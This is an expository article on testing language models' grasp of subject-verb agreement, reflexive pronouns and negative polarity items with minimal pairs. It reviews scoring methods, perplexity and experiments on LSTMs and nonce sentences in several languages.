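# Testing Language Models on Agreement, Reflexive Pronouns and Negative Polarity Items

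## The three dependencies and how a language model is tested on them

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical, and "*The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is not. Linguists mark ungrammatical sentences with an asterisk. Targeted syntactic evaluation uses pairs like this one to test language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to words and sentences. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and its score is the share of pairs it gets right. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2016, and many of the tests involve dependencies, which are grammatical links between two words in which one constrains the form or presence of the other. Three dependencies recur in tests of English: the agreement of a verb with its subject, the link between a reflexive pronoun such as "himself" and the noun it refers back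 to, and the restriction of words such as "ever" and "any" to negative and similar contexts.

The verb in the opening example has to agree with "keys". The nearest noun is "cabinet", which is singular, so the rule "agree with the most recent noun" wrongly produces "is". The rule usually works because English sentences are often short and the subject often stands right before its verb, as Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) point out in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. It fails when a noun of the opposite number, called an attractor, comes between the subject and the verb, as "forewings" does in "The length of the forewings is 12-13". If the intervening noun has the same number as the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinets are on the table", the rule gives the right verb even though it picks the wrong noun. Choosing correctly every time requires finding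 the head of the subject, which depends on how the words group into phrases as well as on their order.

### Agreement, reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items

In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) built test sentences for all three dependencies, some with the linked words close together and some with a clause between them. A dependency is short if its two words are adjacent or in the same simple clause, and long if a phrase or clause separates them.

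A short example of subject-verb agreement is "The author laughs/*laugh", where the asterisk marks the incorrect verb. A longer one is "The farmer that the parents love swims/*swim", in which the relative clause "that the parents love" modifies the noun "farmer". It is an object relative clause because the farmer is the object of "love". In a subject relative clause, as in "The officers that love the skater smile/*smiles", the modified noun is the subject of the verb inside the clause. The object version is the harder test because one subject and verb ("parents", "love") come between another subject and its verb ("farmer", "swims"). The plural noun and verb just before "swims" both favour the wrong form.

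A reflexive pronoun ("himself", "herself", "themselves") must match its antecedent, the noun it refers to, in number and gender, as in "The senators embarrassed themselves/*herself". The antecedent must also be in the same clause as the pronoun, so it is not always the nearest noun or the first noun in the sentence. In "The manager that the architects like doubted himself/*themselves", the nearest noun, "architects", is inside a relative clause and cannot be the antecedent. In "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself/*themselves", the antecedent is "pilot", not the first noun, "bankers".

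Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words such as "ever" and "any" that, roughly, need a negative expression, called a licensor, to permit them. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "*Most students have ever lived here" is not. In the long version, both sentences contain "no", but in different positions: "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" and "*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". A program that only checked for "no" somewhere before "ever" would accept both.

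The two sentences differ in whether the negative phrase c-commands "ever". In a simplified tree, the whole sentence splits into two branches, the subject "no authors that the security guards like" and the predicate "have ever been famous". Two branches that split from the same point are sisters, and a phrase c-commands everything inside its sister. The negative subject therefore c-commands "ever", which is inside the predicate, and licenses it. The relative clause inside the subject splits in the same way, into "the security guards" and "like". The ungrammatical sentence has a tree of the same shape, but its negative phrase is "no security guards", whose sister is only "like". "Ever" is outside that sister, so it is not licensed.

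A reflexive's antecedent must also c-command it. "The manager that the architects like" c-commands "himself", and "the architects" does not. The antecedent must be in the same clause as well. In the sentence about the bankers and the pilot, both nouns c-command the pronoun, and only the clause boundary rules out the bankers. For NPIs, c-command by a negative expression is an approximation that suffices for most of the tests, though linguists disagree about exactly what licenses them.

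### What a language model computes

Given the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The chain rule of probability, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, set it out, turns these word-by-word predictions into the probability of a whole sentence:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Multiplying many small probabilities soon gives a tiny number, so researchers add their logarithms instead. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability in its context, −log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), where the bar means "given". The less likely the model rates a word, the higher its surprisal. The surprisals of the words in a sentence add up to the negative log probability of the sentence.

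The tests use three kinds of model. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the few words just before it (one for a bigram model, two for a trigram model, four for a 5-gram model). It divides the number of times the whole sequence occurs in the training text by the number of times those preceding words occur. If the text never contains the sequence, the model can fall back on a shorter one. A 5-gram model predicting the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are" can use "keys", which is the fourth word back. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", "keys" is the fifth word back, so the model cannot use it. Since any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, no fixed window covers every case. The n-gram model is therefore a useful control, because its accuracy indicates how well a model can do using the statistics of neighbouring words without any grasp of structure.

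A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a simple version with the update hₜ = g(Uhₜ₋₁ + Wxₜ), where hₜ is the new state, hₜ₋₁ is the old state, xₜ is the list of numbers that represents the current word, U and W are weights set by training, and g is a simple fixed function. The network then converts hₜ into probabilities for the next word. Because the network has no fixed window, the state can in principle hold information from the start of the sentence, but everything it carries forward has to fit in that one list. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds gates, which control how much of its memory the network keeps and how much it replaces after each word. With suitable gate settings, an LSTM could store "singular subject, verb still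 to come" throughout a relative clause. The tests are meant to show whether training on ordinary text produces such settings.

A transformer drops the running memory. For each position, it computes a weight for every earlier position and combines their information according to those weights, an operation known as attention. The verb's position can thus draw directly on "keys", however many words intervene, provided that training has produced attention weights that favour the subject over the attractor. Linzen and Baroni (2020) explain in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that the recurrent link becomes largely redundant once a network can reach a large window of its previous states through attention. The transformer is now the standard architecture for large language models. Like the LSTM, it learns by adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the word that actually comes next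 in a text. Neither network receives labels for subjects or clauses.

### What perplexity leaves out

The usual yardstick for a language model is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text held out from its training. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N)

and lower is better. A model that gives each of three words a probability of one third at every step has a perplexity of 3, so the number works like a count of equally likely options. In an example of Jurafsky and Martin, models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* reached a perplexity of 962 using single-word frequencies, 170 using bigrams and 109 using trigrams.

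Perplexity averages over all words, and few of them test a model's grammar. Most sentences are simple, and local context is enough to predict most words, so Marvin and Linzen argue that perplexity mainly measures knowledge of common word combinations and of meaning. For example, suppose a text contains one verb after an attractor in every thousand words, and two models differ only on those verbs, with one giving the correct verb a tenth of the probability the other does. The worse model's perplexity is then higher by a factor of 10^(1/1000), or about 0.2%, such as 60.14 instead of 60.

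Real models show the same gap. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, compared an LSTM with a network that relied on attention alone. The attention-only network had somewhat better perplexity but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), which covers 34 sets of syntactic tests, reports a substantial dissociation between perplexity and syntactic score across architectures and amounts of training data. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021), both measures improved with more training data, but models trained on the same data had nearly equal perplexity and widely different syntactic scores. Perplexity can therefore reflect the gains from much more training data, but it is a poor way to choose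 between two models that predict text about equally well.

### Why no probability threshold works

The pairs cannot be replaced by a simpler test that counts a sentence as grammatical whenever its probability exceeds some cut-off, ε. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most 1/ε sentences can have a probability above ε. With a cut-off of 0.01, English would have no more than 100 grammatical sentences. A smaller cut-off raises the limit, but the limit is still finite, and English has infinitely many grammatical sentences. *Towards a Statistical Model of Grammaticality* (Clark, Giorgolo and Lappin, 2013) gives this argument briefly, and *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) gives it in more detail.

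The cut-off cannot be zero either, because neural language models give every string of words some probability, even a garbled one. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) conclude that for any ungrammatical string, infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable.

The underlying problem is that a sentence's probability is the chance that a randomly drawn sentence will be that exact one, which depends on much besides grammar. Each added word lowers it, and so do rare words. "I saw a yak" is as acceptable as "I saw a cat" but much less probable. Clark and colleagues trained a trigram model on 600,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, then scored other sentences from the corpus intact, with two words swapped, and in reverse order. The log probabilities of the three versions overlapped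 completely.

Correcting for length and word frequency avoids the counting argument, because infinitely many sentences can have a high average probability per word. It also helps in practice. With corrected scores, the best classifiers in the same study distinguished intact from reversed sentences 98.9% of the time, but only 79.1% of the time when the change was a single swap, which is closer to the subtle errors that matter here. Even with the correction, a threshold does not work well for subtle errors. Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five English collections and scored them with two transformers, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, using raw probability and four corrected versions. They measured separation by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscores a randomly chosen ungrammatical one (0.5 means no separation and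 1 means perfect separation). No scoring method exceeded 0.75. On matched pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time.

### Minimal pairs and the three ways of scoring them

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not. Because both have the same length and nearly the same words, comparing their probabilities avoids most of the problems with judging grammaticality by a probability threshold. In Hu and colleagues' formal account of this idea, a string's probability depends on how likely people are to express its message and on whether the string expresses that message grammatically. If two strings carry the same message and only one contains an error, the grammatical one should be more probable.

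There are three common ways to compare the two members of a pair, and Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, an English benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, define them side by side. Full-sentence scoring compares the probabilities of the two complete sentences. The model is correct if

P(grammatical sentence) > P(ungrammatical sentence)

One-prefix scoring feeds the model a beginning c that both sentences share and compares two critical words, the right one and the wrong one, at the point where the sentences part:

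P(right word | c) > P(wrong word | c)

Two-prefix scoring keeps the critical word w the same and changes what comes before it:

P(w | grammatical beginning) > P(w | ungrammatical beginning)

The pair "The author laughs/*laugh" shows how the methods relate. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Step | "The author laughs." | "*The author laugh." |
|---|---|---|
| "The" at the start | 0.05 | 0.05 |
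| "author" after "The" | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| the verb after "The author" | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| the full stop after the verb | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| product: the whole sentence | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Full-sentence scoring compares the bottom row, where the grammatical sentence is 16 times as probable. One-prefix scoring compares only the verbs, whose probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0005 differ by a factor of 8, or 3 bits of surprisal. The two words before the verb have the same probability in both sentences, so the remaining factor of 2 comes from the full stop. Two-prefix scoring needs a different pair, "The author laughs" and "*The authors laughs". If "laughs" has a probability of 0.004 after "The author" and 0.0002 after "The authors", the model is again correct.

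The full stop did not change the result here, but words after the critical one can. Warstadt and colleagues give the example "The cats are/*is numerous". Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.04 after "The cats" and "are" only 0.02, which is an agreement error. If "numerous" then has a probability of 0.001 after "are" and 0.0001 after "is", the grammatical sentence is still 5 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. Full-sentence scoring therefore counts the item as correct, while one-prefix scoring counts it as wrong.

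The prefix methods avoid this, but they require the ungrammatical sentence to become ungrammatical exactly at the critical word. Agreement and reflexives fit one-prefix scoring well because the two sentences are identical up to "swims" or "swim", or "himself" or "themselves". However, one-prefix scoring compares two different words, and one may be much more frequent in text than the other. Two-prefix scoring removes that problem by using the same word in both sentences, but then the beginnings differ.

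NPIs are harder to test than agreement or reflexives. In "No/*Most students have ever lived here", the sentences differ at the first word, but the error appears only at "ever", so one-prefix scoring cannot handle the pair. One-prefix scoring works if the test instead compares the NPI with another adverb, as in the BLiMP pair "The truck has clearly/*ever tipped over", but then the adverbs' frequencies affect the result. Full-sentence scoring can handle the original pair, which is why Marvin and Linzen adopted it. But it also counts the difference in probability between the openings "No students" and "Most students", which has nothing to do with "ever".

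Two-prefix scoring compares the probability of the same NPI after two different prefixes. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (Wilcox, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compares the probability of "ever" after "No senator that supported the measure has" and after "*The senator that supported no measure has". It also includes versions with "no" in both places and in neither, so that the effect of each "no" can be measured separately. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018) uses the same kind of design and counts a model as successful if "no" in the licensing position strongly lowers the surprisal of "ever" and "no" in the other position does not lower it at all. The three scoring methods give broadly similar totals over a large and varied set of pairs, but they can differ on particular constructions.

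Whichever method a test uses, each item has two possible outcomes, so a model whose probabilities bore no relation to grammar would score 50%, which is counted as chance. A model that consistently follows a wrong rule can also score 50%. For agreement, Marvin and Linzen used all four combinations of a singular or plural subject with a singular or plural second noun. A model that always favours the singular verb gets two of the four right, and so does a model that always follows the nearest noun. Scores for each combination distinguish the two rules, and the nearest-noun rule scores zero on sentences with attractors. Sentences from a natural corpus are not balanced in this way. In the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, 32% of the subjects were plural, so a program that always answered "singular" would have been right 68% of the time.

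## Verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences: Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016)

Early work on whether recurrent networks can learn sentence structure mostly used small artificial languages, but Linzen and colleagues used ordinary English. They collected Wikipedia sentences of fewer than 50 words that contained a present-tense verb, choosing one verb at random if there were several. They cut each sentence off just before the verb and trained a network to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the right answer is "plural".

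Nobody had to mark the subjects by hand, because the verb in the original sentence gives the answer. The researchers used an automatic parser only afterwards, to sort the test sentences by the distance between subject and verb and by the nouns in between. The search produced about 1.35 million problems. The researchers used about 121,500 of them (9%) for training, 13,500 (1%) to decide when to stop training, and the remaining 1.21 million (90%) for testing. The test set had to be that large because some of the most informative constructions are rare.

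The network was small. It turned each word into a list of 50 numbers, passed these lists in order to an LSTM with 50 units, and fed the LSTM's final state to a classifier that chose between singular and plural. Its input was whole words, not letters, so it couldn't use the final "-s" of most plural nouns and had to learn from the verbs that followed whether each noun was singular or plural. Linzen and colleagues limited the vocabulary to 10,000 words and replaced rarer words with a part-of-speech label. This label includes number, so it revealed whether the subject was singular or plural in about 7% of cases. They trained the network 20 times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

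For comparison, they trained two baseline networks on the nouns alone, in their original order, so the input for the example above is just "keys cabinet". One baseline received only common nouns, and the other also received pronouns and proper nouns. Neither received other verbs or words such as "to", "that" and "who", which indicate how the nouns relate to one another. Any advantage of the full network over these baselines must come from such words.

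### Why high overall accuracy is uninformative

The full network predicted the wrong number in 0.83% of the test sentences. The baselines were wrong in 4.2% (common nouns) and 4.5% (all nouns), about five times as often. Even so, a network can get about 95% of verbs right from a list of nouns alone.

The reason is that most of the sentences are easy. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found no attractors between subject and verb in 94.7% of the sentences in the same test set, one attractor in 4.3%, and four in only 561 sentences, or 0.05%. A program that always copied the number of the nearest noun would therefore be right about 95% of the time without identifying the subject. A model that failed on every sentence with three or more attractors would lose less than a quarter of a percentage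 point, so the overall score has the same weakness as perplexity.

### Distance and interference

A long dependency could be hard for a recurrent network because the subject's number fades from the network's state as more words go by, or because other nouns interfere with it. Distance and the number of intervening nouns usually increase together, since a longer stretch of text tends to contain more nouns.

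Linzen and colleagues separated the effect of distance from that of intervening nouns by first examining only sentences with no noun between subject and verb. In these, the error rate did not rise considerably as the distance grew to 15 words, and there were very few examples with longer distances. In most training sentences the subject was next to the verb or one word away, so the network had generalised from short distances to rare ones of ten words or more. The researchers then examined sentences with intervening nouns and sorted them by whether the last of those nouns was singular or plural.

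| Subject | No noun in between | Last noun in between has the same number | Last noun in between is an attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 0.4% errors | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| Plural | 1% | 1.4% | 5.4% |

An extra noun of the same number also makes the sentence longer, but it hardly raised the error rate, whereas an attractor raised it several times over. This suggests that the errors came mainly from interference rather than distance. The low error rates in the middle column do not prove that the network found the subject, however, because it would have predicted the right verb even if it had tracked the wrong noun.

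Even with an attractor, the error rates are far below the 32% that always answering "singular" would give. On sentences with an attractor, the baseline that received only common nouns had an error rate of 46.4%, and the baseline that received only nouns, but of all kinds, had an error rate of 40%.

To test whether the effect of attractors accumulates, the researchers kept only sentences in which all the intervening nouns had the same number. They included sentences like "The roses in the vase by the door are red", which has two singular attractors, but excluded ones like "The roses in the vase by the chairs are red", because the plural "chairs" might cancel out the effect of "vase". The LSTM's error rate rose gradually from 4.1% with one attractor to 17.6% with four, while the baselines had error rates of up to 84% with four. A simple recurrent network without gates made about twice as many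 errors as the LSTM overall, so the gates helped but did not change the general pattern.

The LSTM's 17.6% error rate on sentences with four attractors is far below 84%, but it is weaker evidence that the network identified the subject than it first appears, because a shortcut could produce a similar score. Kuncoro and colleagues found that in about 80% of the sentences with several attractors, the subject is also the first noun. A network that stored only the number of the first noun would therefore make errors in at most about 20% of them. Linzen and Baroni's survey of this research lists undue attention to the first noun among the LSTM's simple heuristics. However, the baselines also had access to the first noun and still failed, so the LSTM must have used the other words to work out which nouns to ignore.

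Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, extended the idea of a baseline without grammar to French. A French past participle agrees with its object if the object comes first, as in "les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" ("the offers that the directors have accepted"). The researchers tested four rules that ignore sentence structure: agree with the first noun, with the last noun, with the last word marked for number, or with whichever number is more common among the preceding words. The rules were right in 60.3% to 88.6% of the test sentences, and an LSTM was right in 80.8%, less often than the best rule. The LSTM scored 96.4% where all four rules were right, but 34.9%, well below chance, where all four were wrong. The distance between the object and the participle again mattered little, lowering accuracy only slightly as it grew.

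The attractor effect has also held up in larger experiments and newer models. Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, repeated the 2016 experiment on about 24 million examples. They also kept test sentences in which some intervening nouns agreed with the subject, which Linzen and colleagues had excluded from the attractor counts. Their results were broadly compatible with those of the 2016 study, though they could not reproduce its near-perfect accuracy on sentences without attractors. Accuracy fell when they replaced all but the 100 most common words with part-of-speech labels, although they had expected the labels to make agreement easier to learn by showing the grammatical pattern more plainly. The networks apparently used the identity or meaning of particular words as well as structure.

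According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), language models learn simple agreement early in training, but their accuracy still drops when an attractor intervenes. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) taught invented nouns to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, and tested the models with up to three attractors. The models chose the right verb more often than chance even with three attractors, but their accuracy declined with each one added.

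### Relative clauses

The effect of an attractor on the error rate depends on the phrase that contains it. Linzen and colleagues compared sentences with exactly one attractor and no other intervening noun. With no relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", the error rate was 3.2%. With a relative clause introduced by a word such as "that", as in "The landmarks that this article lists here are", it was 9.9%. Without that word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are", it was 25%, only slightly better than always answering "singular".

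The verb inside a relative clause usually agrees with the attractor, which adds a second misleading cue. The attractor is often a subject too, so even the rule "agree with the most recent subject" gives the wrong answer. When "that" is missing, only word order marks the start of the clause. The jump in error rate from 9.9% to 25% therefore suggests that the network relied heavily on function words to identify sentence structure.

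A manual check of 200 errors found other weaknesses. The network often picked the wrong head in noun compounds. For example, it predicted a singular verb after "Conservation refugees". It also predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", which contains no plural noun, probably because "drives" can be a plural noun as well as a verb and so acted as an attractor. In some other cases the difficulty was deciding whether the subject was singular or plural, as in "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy". Errors like this are weak evidence about syntax, because the task requires both finding the subject and knowing its number.

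Linzen and colleagues reduced the network's errors slightly by training it only on sentences with at least one intervening noun. Its error rate on sentences with exactly one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%. The gain was smaller on sentences with more attractors, so the network did not learn a rule that carried over fully to harder cases.

Linzen and Leonard (2018) later found a way in which length does matter, in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. They trained new LSTMs, with either 50 or 1,000 units, on the number-prediction task. They tested them on beginnings such as "The lion that the tigers ate" and on longer versions, such as "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate". Just before "ate", the network should expect a plural verb, to agree with "tigers". Just after it, the relative clause is over and the network should expect a singular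 verb, to agree with "lion". As the clause grew longer, errors before "ate" became more common and errors after it became rarer, because the predictions in both places shifted towards agreeing with the main subject. The networks had apparently learned that relative clauses tend to be short, so after enough words they made predictions as if the clause had already ended.

The heuristic is reasonable for most English text, but added words can help or hurt depending on where the test falls. The 2016 test of distance could not show this because it covered only sentences without intervening nouns. The larger networks had the same pattern of errors as the smaller ones at slightly lower rates, with 24% against 30% in the hardest condition. People also make attraction errors, but they did not share the networks' particular difficulty with relative clauses.

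### Four ways to train the network

In all the 2016 results so far, the network was trained to predict the number of a verb. This objective is a strong hint, because it reveals where a verb belongs and that only number matters. Linzen and colleagues therefore compared it with three others.

| Training objective | Example input | Answer the network learns to give | Errors on all test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
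| Number prediction | "The keys to the cabinet" | "plural" | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | "The keys to the cabinet", plus the verb in its singular form, "is" | "plural" | 0.8% |
| Grammaticality judgement | "The keys to the cabinet are here." | "grammatical" | 2.5% |
| Next-word prediction | "The keys to the cabinet" | "are" | 6.78% |

Verb inflection is the same task as number prediction, except that the network also receives the verb, always in its singular form. The verb can help it find the subject by meaning alone. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", only "people" is a plausible subject for "eat", so a network could choose correctly without analyzing the sentence's structure. Receiving the verb had a small but statistically significant effect.

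For grammaticality judgement, the researchers made half of the training sentences ungrammatical by switching the number of the verb. The network processed the whole sentence before learning whether it was grammatical, and it was not told which word was wrong or that the label depended on a verb and its subject. Linzen and colleagues modelled this task on the judgements that linguists collect from people, but they pointed out that people rarely learn a language from sentences labelled as errors. The labels were slightly noisy because a few switched sentences remain acceptable. Some dialects of English, for example, allow both verb forms with collective nouns such as "group". This network made three times as many errors as the number-prediction network, but far fewer than the baselines. An LSTM can therefore learn agreement from quite indirect evidence, as long as the evidence concerns grammar.

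Of the four set-ups, only next-word prediction tests a language model in the usual sense, because that is how language models are ordinarily trained. Linzen and colleagues used one-prefix scoring to compare the two forms of the verb in the original sentence, such as "write" and "writes".

The next-word network made eight times as many errors as the number-prediction network and did worse overall than the baselines, though the baselines were trained directly on verb number. The gap was wider on sentences with attractors. With one attractor, the next-word network was wrong on 32.6% of a sample of test sentences. With four, it was wrong about 70% of the time, according to Jia (2019), in a post on the Stanford NLP Reading Group's blog. A network that had only lost track of the subject would be wrong about half the time, so the attractors were pushing its predictions towards the wrong form.

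### The Google LM and the authors' conclusion

Linzen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison between objectives was not entirely fair. The next-word network had to use its 50 units to predict which of 10,000 possible words came next, while the others only had to choose between two answers. The next-word network also gets little of its training signal from sentences with attractors. In the test set of about 26.5 million words and punctuation marks, fewer than 65,000 of the tested verbs follow an attractor, or roughly one for every 400 words.

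To check whether size was the problem, they tested a much larger public language model, which they called the Google LM. It was a two-layer LSTM with 8,192 units in each layer and 1.04 billion parameters, almost 2,000 times as many as their own model. It was trained on about a billion words and had a vocabulary of 800,000. Testing took about five seconds per sentence, which made the full set impractical, so they used 500 random sentences for each number of attractors.

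The larger model, the Google LM, did only a little better. With one attractor it made 28.5% errors, against 32.6% for the small next-word network on the same sentences. Its error rate rose less with additional attractors than the small network's did, but by Bernardy and Lappin's reading of the results, it was still wrong in about 45% of the sentences with four attractors, which is worse than always answering "singular". The number-prediction network, with a tiny fraction of the parameters and several hundred times less training data, made 17.6% errors with four attractors.

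Linzen and colleagues took this as evidence that neither model size nor lack of data explained the gap. But the Google LM was a single model, and as Jia notes, it was trained mostly on news, whereas the test sentences came from Wikipedia. The small next-word network was also trained only once, with the same 50 units as the others, so the study did not try many ways of building a good language model. The results show that these two next-word models handled attractors badly, but they are weaker evidence about what next-word training can achieve in general.

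Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg nevertheless concluded that an LSTM can learn to approximate agreement fairly well if it is trained directly on agreement, but that next-word prediction is not enough by itself. They advised developers of systems for translation or text generation to add direct training on grammar, and they thought the need for such training made LSTMs less plausible as models of how children learn language. Enguehard, Goldberg and Linzen (2017) followed up the idea of combined training by teaching a single network agreement together with a second task, either next-word prediction or labelling each word with its grammatical category. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon revised the conclusion about next-word training. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, they found that a better-tuned LSTM trained only to predict the next word came close to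 the number-prediction network on the same test set.

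## Agreement in nonsense sentences and in languages other than English

A model can choose the right verb in "The dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" without working out which noun is the subject. Dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, so it only needs to know which words tend to occur together. Gulordava and colleagues pointed out that the 2016 experiment could not rule out that models relied on such clues, and they took Bernardy and Lappin's results as a sign that the clues help. They therefore tested LSTMs on nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless, like the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Word meanings in a nonce sentence give no hint about which noun goes with the verb, so a model has to use the words' grammatical forms and arrangement.

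### Turning treebank sentences into nonsense

The test sentences came from treebanks, which are collections of text labelled with each word's part of speech, form and grammatical link to another word. The researchers used the Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian treebanks from Universal Dependencies, which applies one labelling scheme to many languages. A program searched for pairs of linked words and recorded the parts of speech of the two words and of the phrases between them. For example, "The girl the boys like is" has the pattern noun, verb, verb. The program kept a pattern only if at least three words stood between the linked words, the two always agreed in number, and there were at least ten singular and ten plural instances. The agreement condition removes links such as the one between an English verb and its object, since "sees" can take either "a dog" or "dogs".

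This method doesn't need a list of constructions in advance, and it found other kinds of agreement besides subject-verb agreement. In Russian, for example, it found adjectives that agree with a noun several words away. In all four languages it found pairs of verbs that share a subject, as in "It presents the case for marriage equality and states". It found only two patterns in English, which has the fewest distinct word forms, compared with 21 in Russian.

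The researchers then made nine nonsense versions of each sentence. They replaced every noun, verb, adjective, adverb and number with a random word of the same part of speech and form, and kept words such as "the", "for" and "and". The example above became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They avoided replacements that are often used as another part of speech, because many English words can be either a plural noun or a singular verb.

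They used one-prefix scoring, so an LSTM is correct on this example if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find" after "and". The score compares only these two forms. Neither form was ever the most probable next word in a nonce sentence, because the LSTMs gave more probability to common words that fitted the context better. They trained the LSTMs only to predict the next word, on about 80 million words of Wikipedia text per language. For each language, they trained 68 LSTMs with different sizes and settings and averaged the scores of the five with the lowest perplexity.

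### Accuracy in four languages

The researchers compared the LSTMs with three baselines: a rule that picks whichever of the two forms is more frequent in the training text, a 5-gram model, and an LSTM limited to a five-word window. Each cell in the lower rows gives the percentage correct on original sentences, then on nonce sentences.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
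| Constructions | 8 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| Original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| More frequent form | 54.6 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
| 5-gram model | 63.9 / 52.8 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 56.8 |
| LSTM, five-word window | 81.8 / 78.0 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 85.7 |
| LSTM, no fixed window | 92.1 / 85.5 | 81.0 / 74.1 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

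On nonce sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as always picking the more frequent form, so counts of neighbouring words help little when words are combined at random. The unrestricted LSTM stayed well above chance in every language, though its accuracy was lower than on ordinary sentences by about 7 points in Italian, English and Russian and by 14 in Hebrew. A qualitative check suggested that some common Hebrew constructions have a second reading in which the "wrong" form is acceptable.

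The window-limited LSTM came within about 3 points of the unrestricted one on Hebrew and Russian nonce sentences, so an unlimited history helped little there. One likely reason is that only 3.6 words on average separate the words that must agree in the Hebrew set, so the first is often still inside the window. The advantage of an unlimited history is clearest in English, at 16 points.

The English figures are also the least reliable, because with only 41 original sentences each one counts for 2.4 percentage points. Accuracy on subjects and verbs with a clause in between fell from 89.6% on original sentences to 68.7% on nonce ones, while accuracy on paired verbs, the other English construction, rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. The researchers attributed the low score on the original paired verbs to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" is acceptable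 as a noun. The nonce versions contained fewer ambiguous forms, so the models did better on them.

Across the 68 model versions in each language, those with lower perplexity tended to have higher agreement accuracy (correlations from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English). This is consistent with the evidence that perplexity is a poor way to distinguish similar models, because these versions varied widely in size and settings.

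### Italian speakers on the same sentences

A drop in accuracy from original to nonce sentences could mean that a model had been relying on meaning, or only that nonsense is hard to read. To find out which, the researchers gave all 119 Italian originals and their 1,071 nonce versions to Italian speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read each sentence up to the critical word and chose between its singular and plural forms. The researchers added an equal number of filler sentences to disguise the purpose, and discarded the answers of anyone who made errors on more than 20% of the fillers. Each sentence received 9.5 judgements on average.

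People chose the right form in 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, while the LSTMs did so in 92.1% and 85.5%. Accuracy on nonsense sentences was thus 6.1 points lower for people and 6.6 points lower for the LSTMs, which suggests that the LSTMs did not depend on meaning much more than people do. Both also became less accurate as the number of attractors rose from none to two, and the decline was steeper in nonsense sentences, though the LSTMs did somewhat worse than people.

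People and the LSTM had trouble with some of the same constructions. In the nonce phrase "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale/i" ("truly pedestrian orchard of rules"), the adjective should agree with the singular "orto", but both favoured the plural, as if the rules were pedestrian. That reading seems reasonable, so a sensible answer is scored as an error. Other items are easier than they look. In two constructions, which supply 27 of the 119 original sentences, the words between the two agreeing words include adjectives with the correct number, so a model can copy the number from a nearby word.

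### How grammatical the nonsense is

Gulordava and colleagues chose replacement words that matched the originals only in part of speech and form. "Stays" cannot normally take an object, so "It stays the shuttle" is ungrammatical as well as meaningless. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues used a stricter method to build nonce sentences in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023). They allowed a replacement only if the treebank contained the same word in the same syntactic context, with the same kind of link to its head and the same kinds of dependents. They also wrote rules for each language, for example to switch between "a" and "an".

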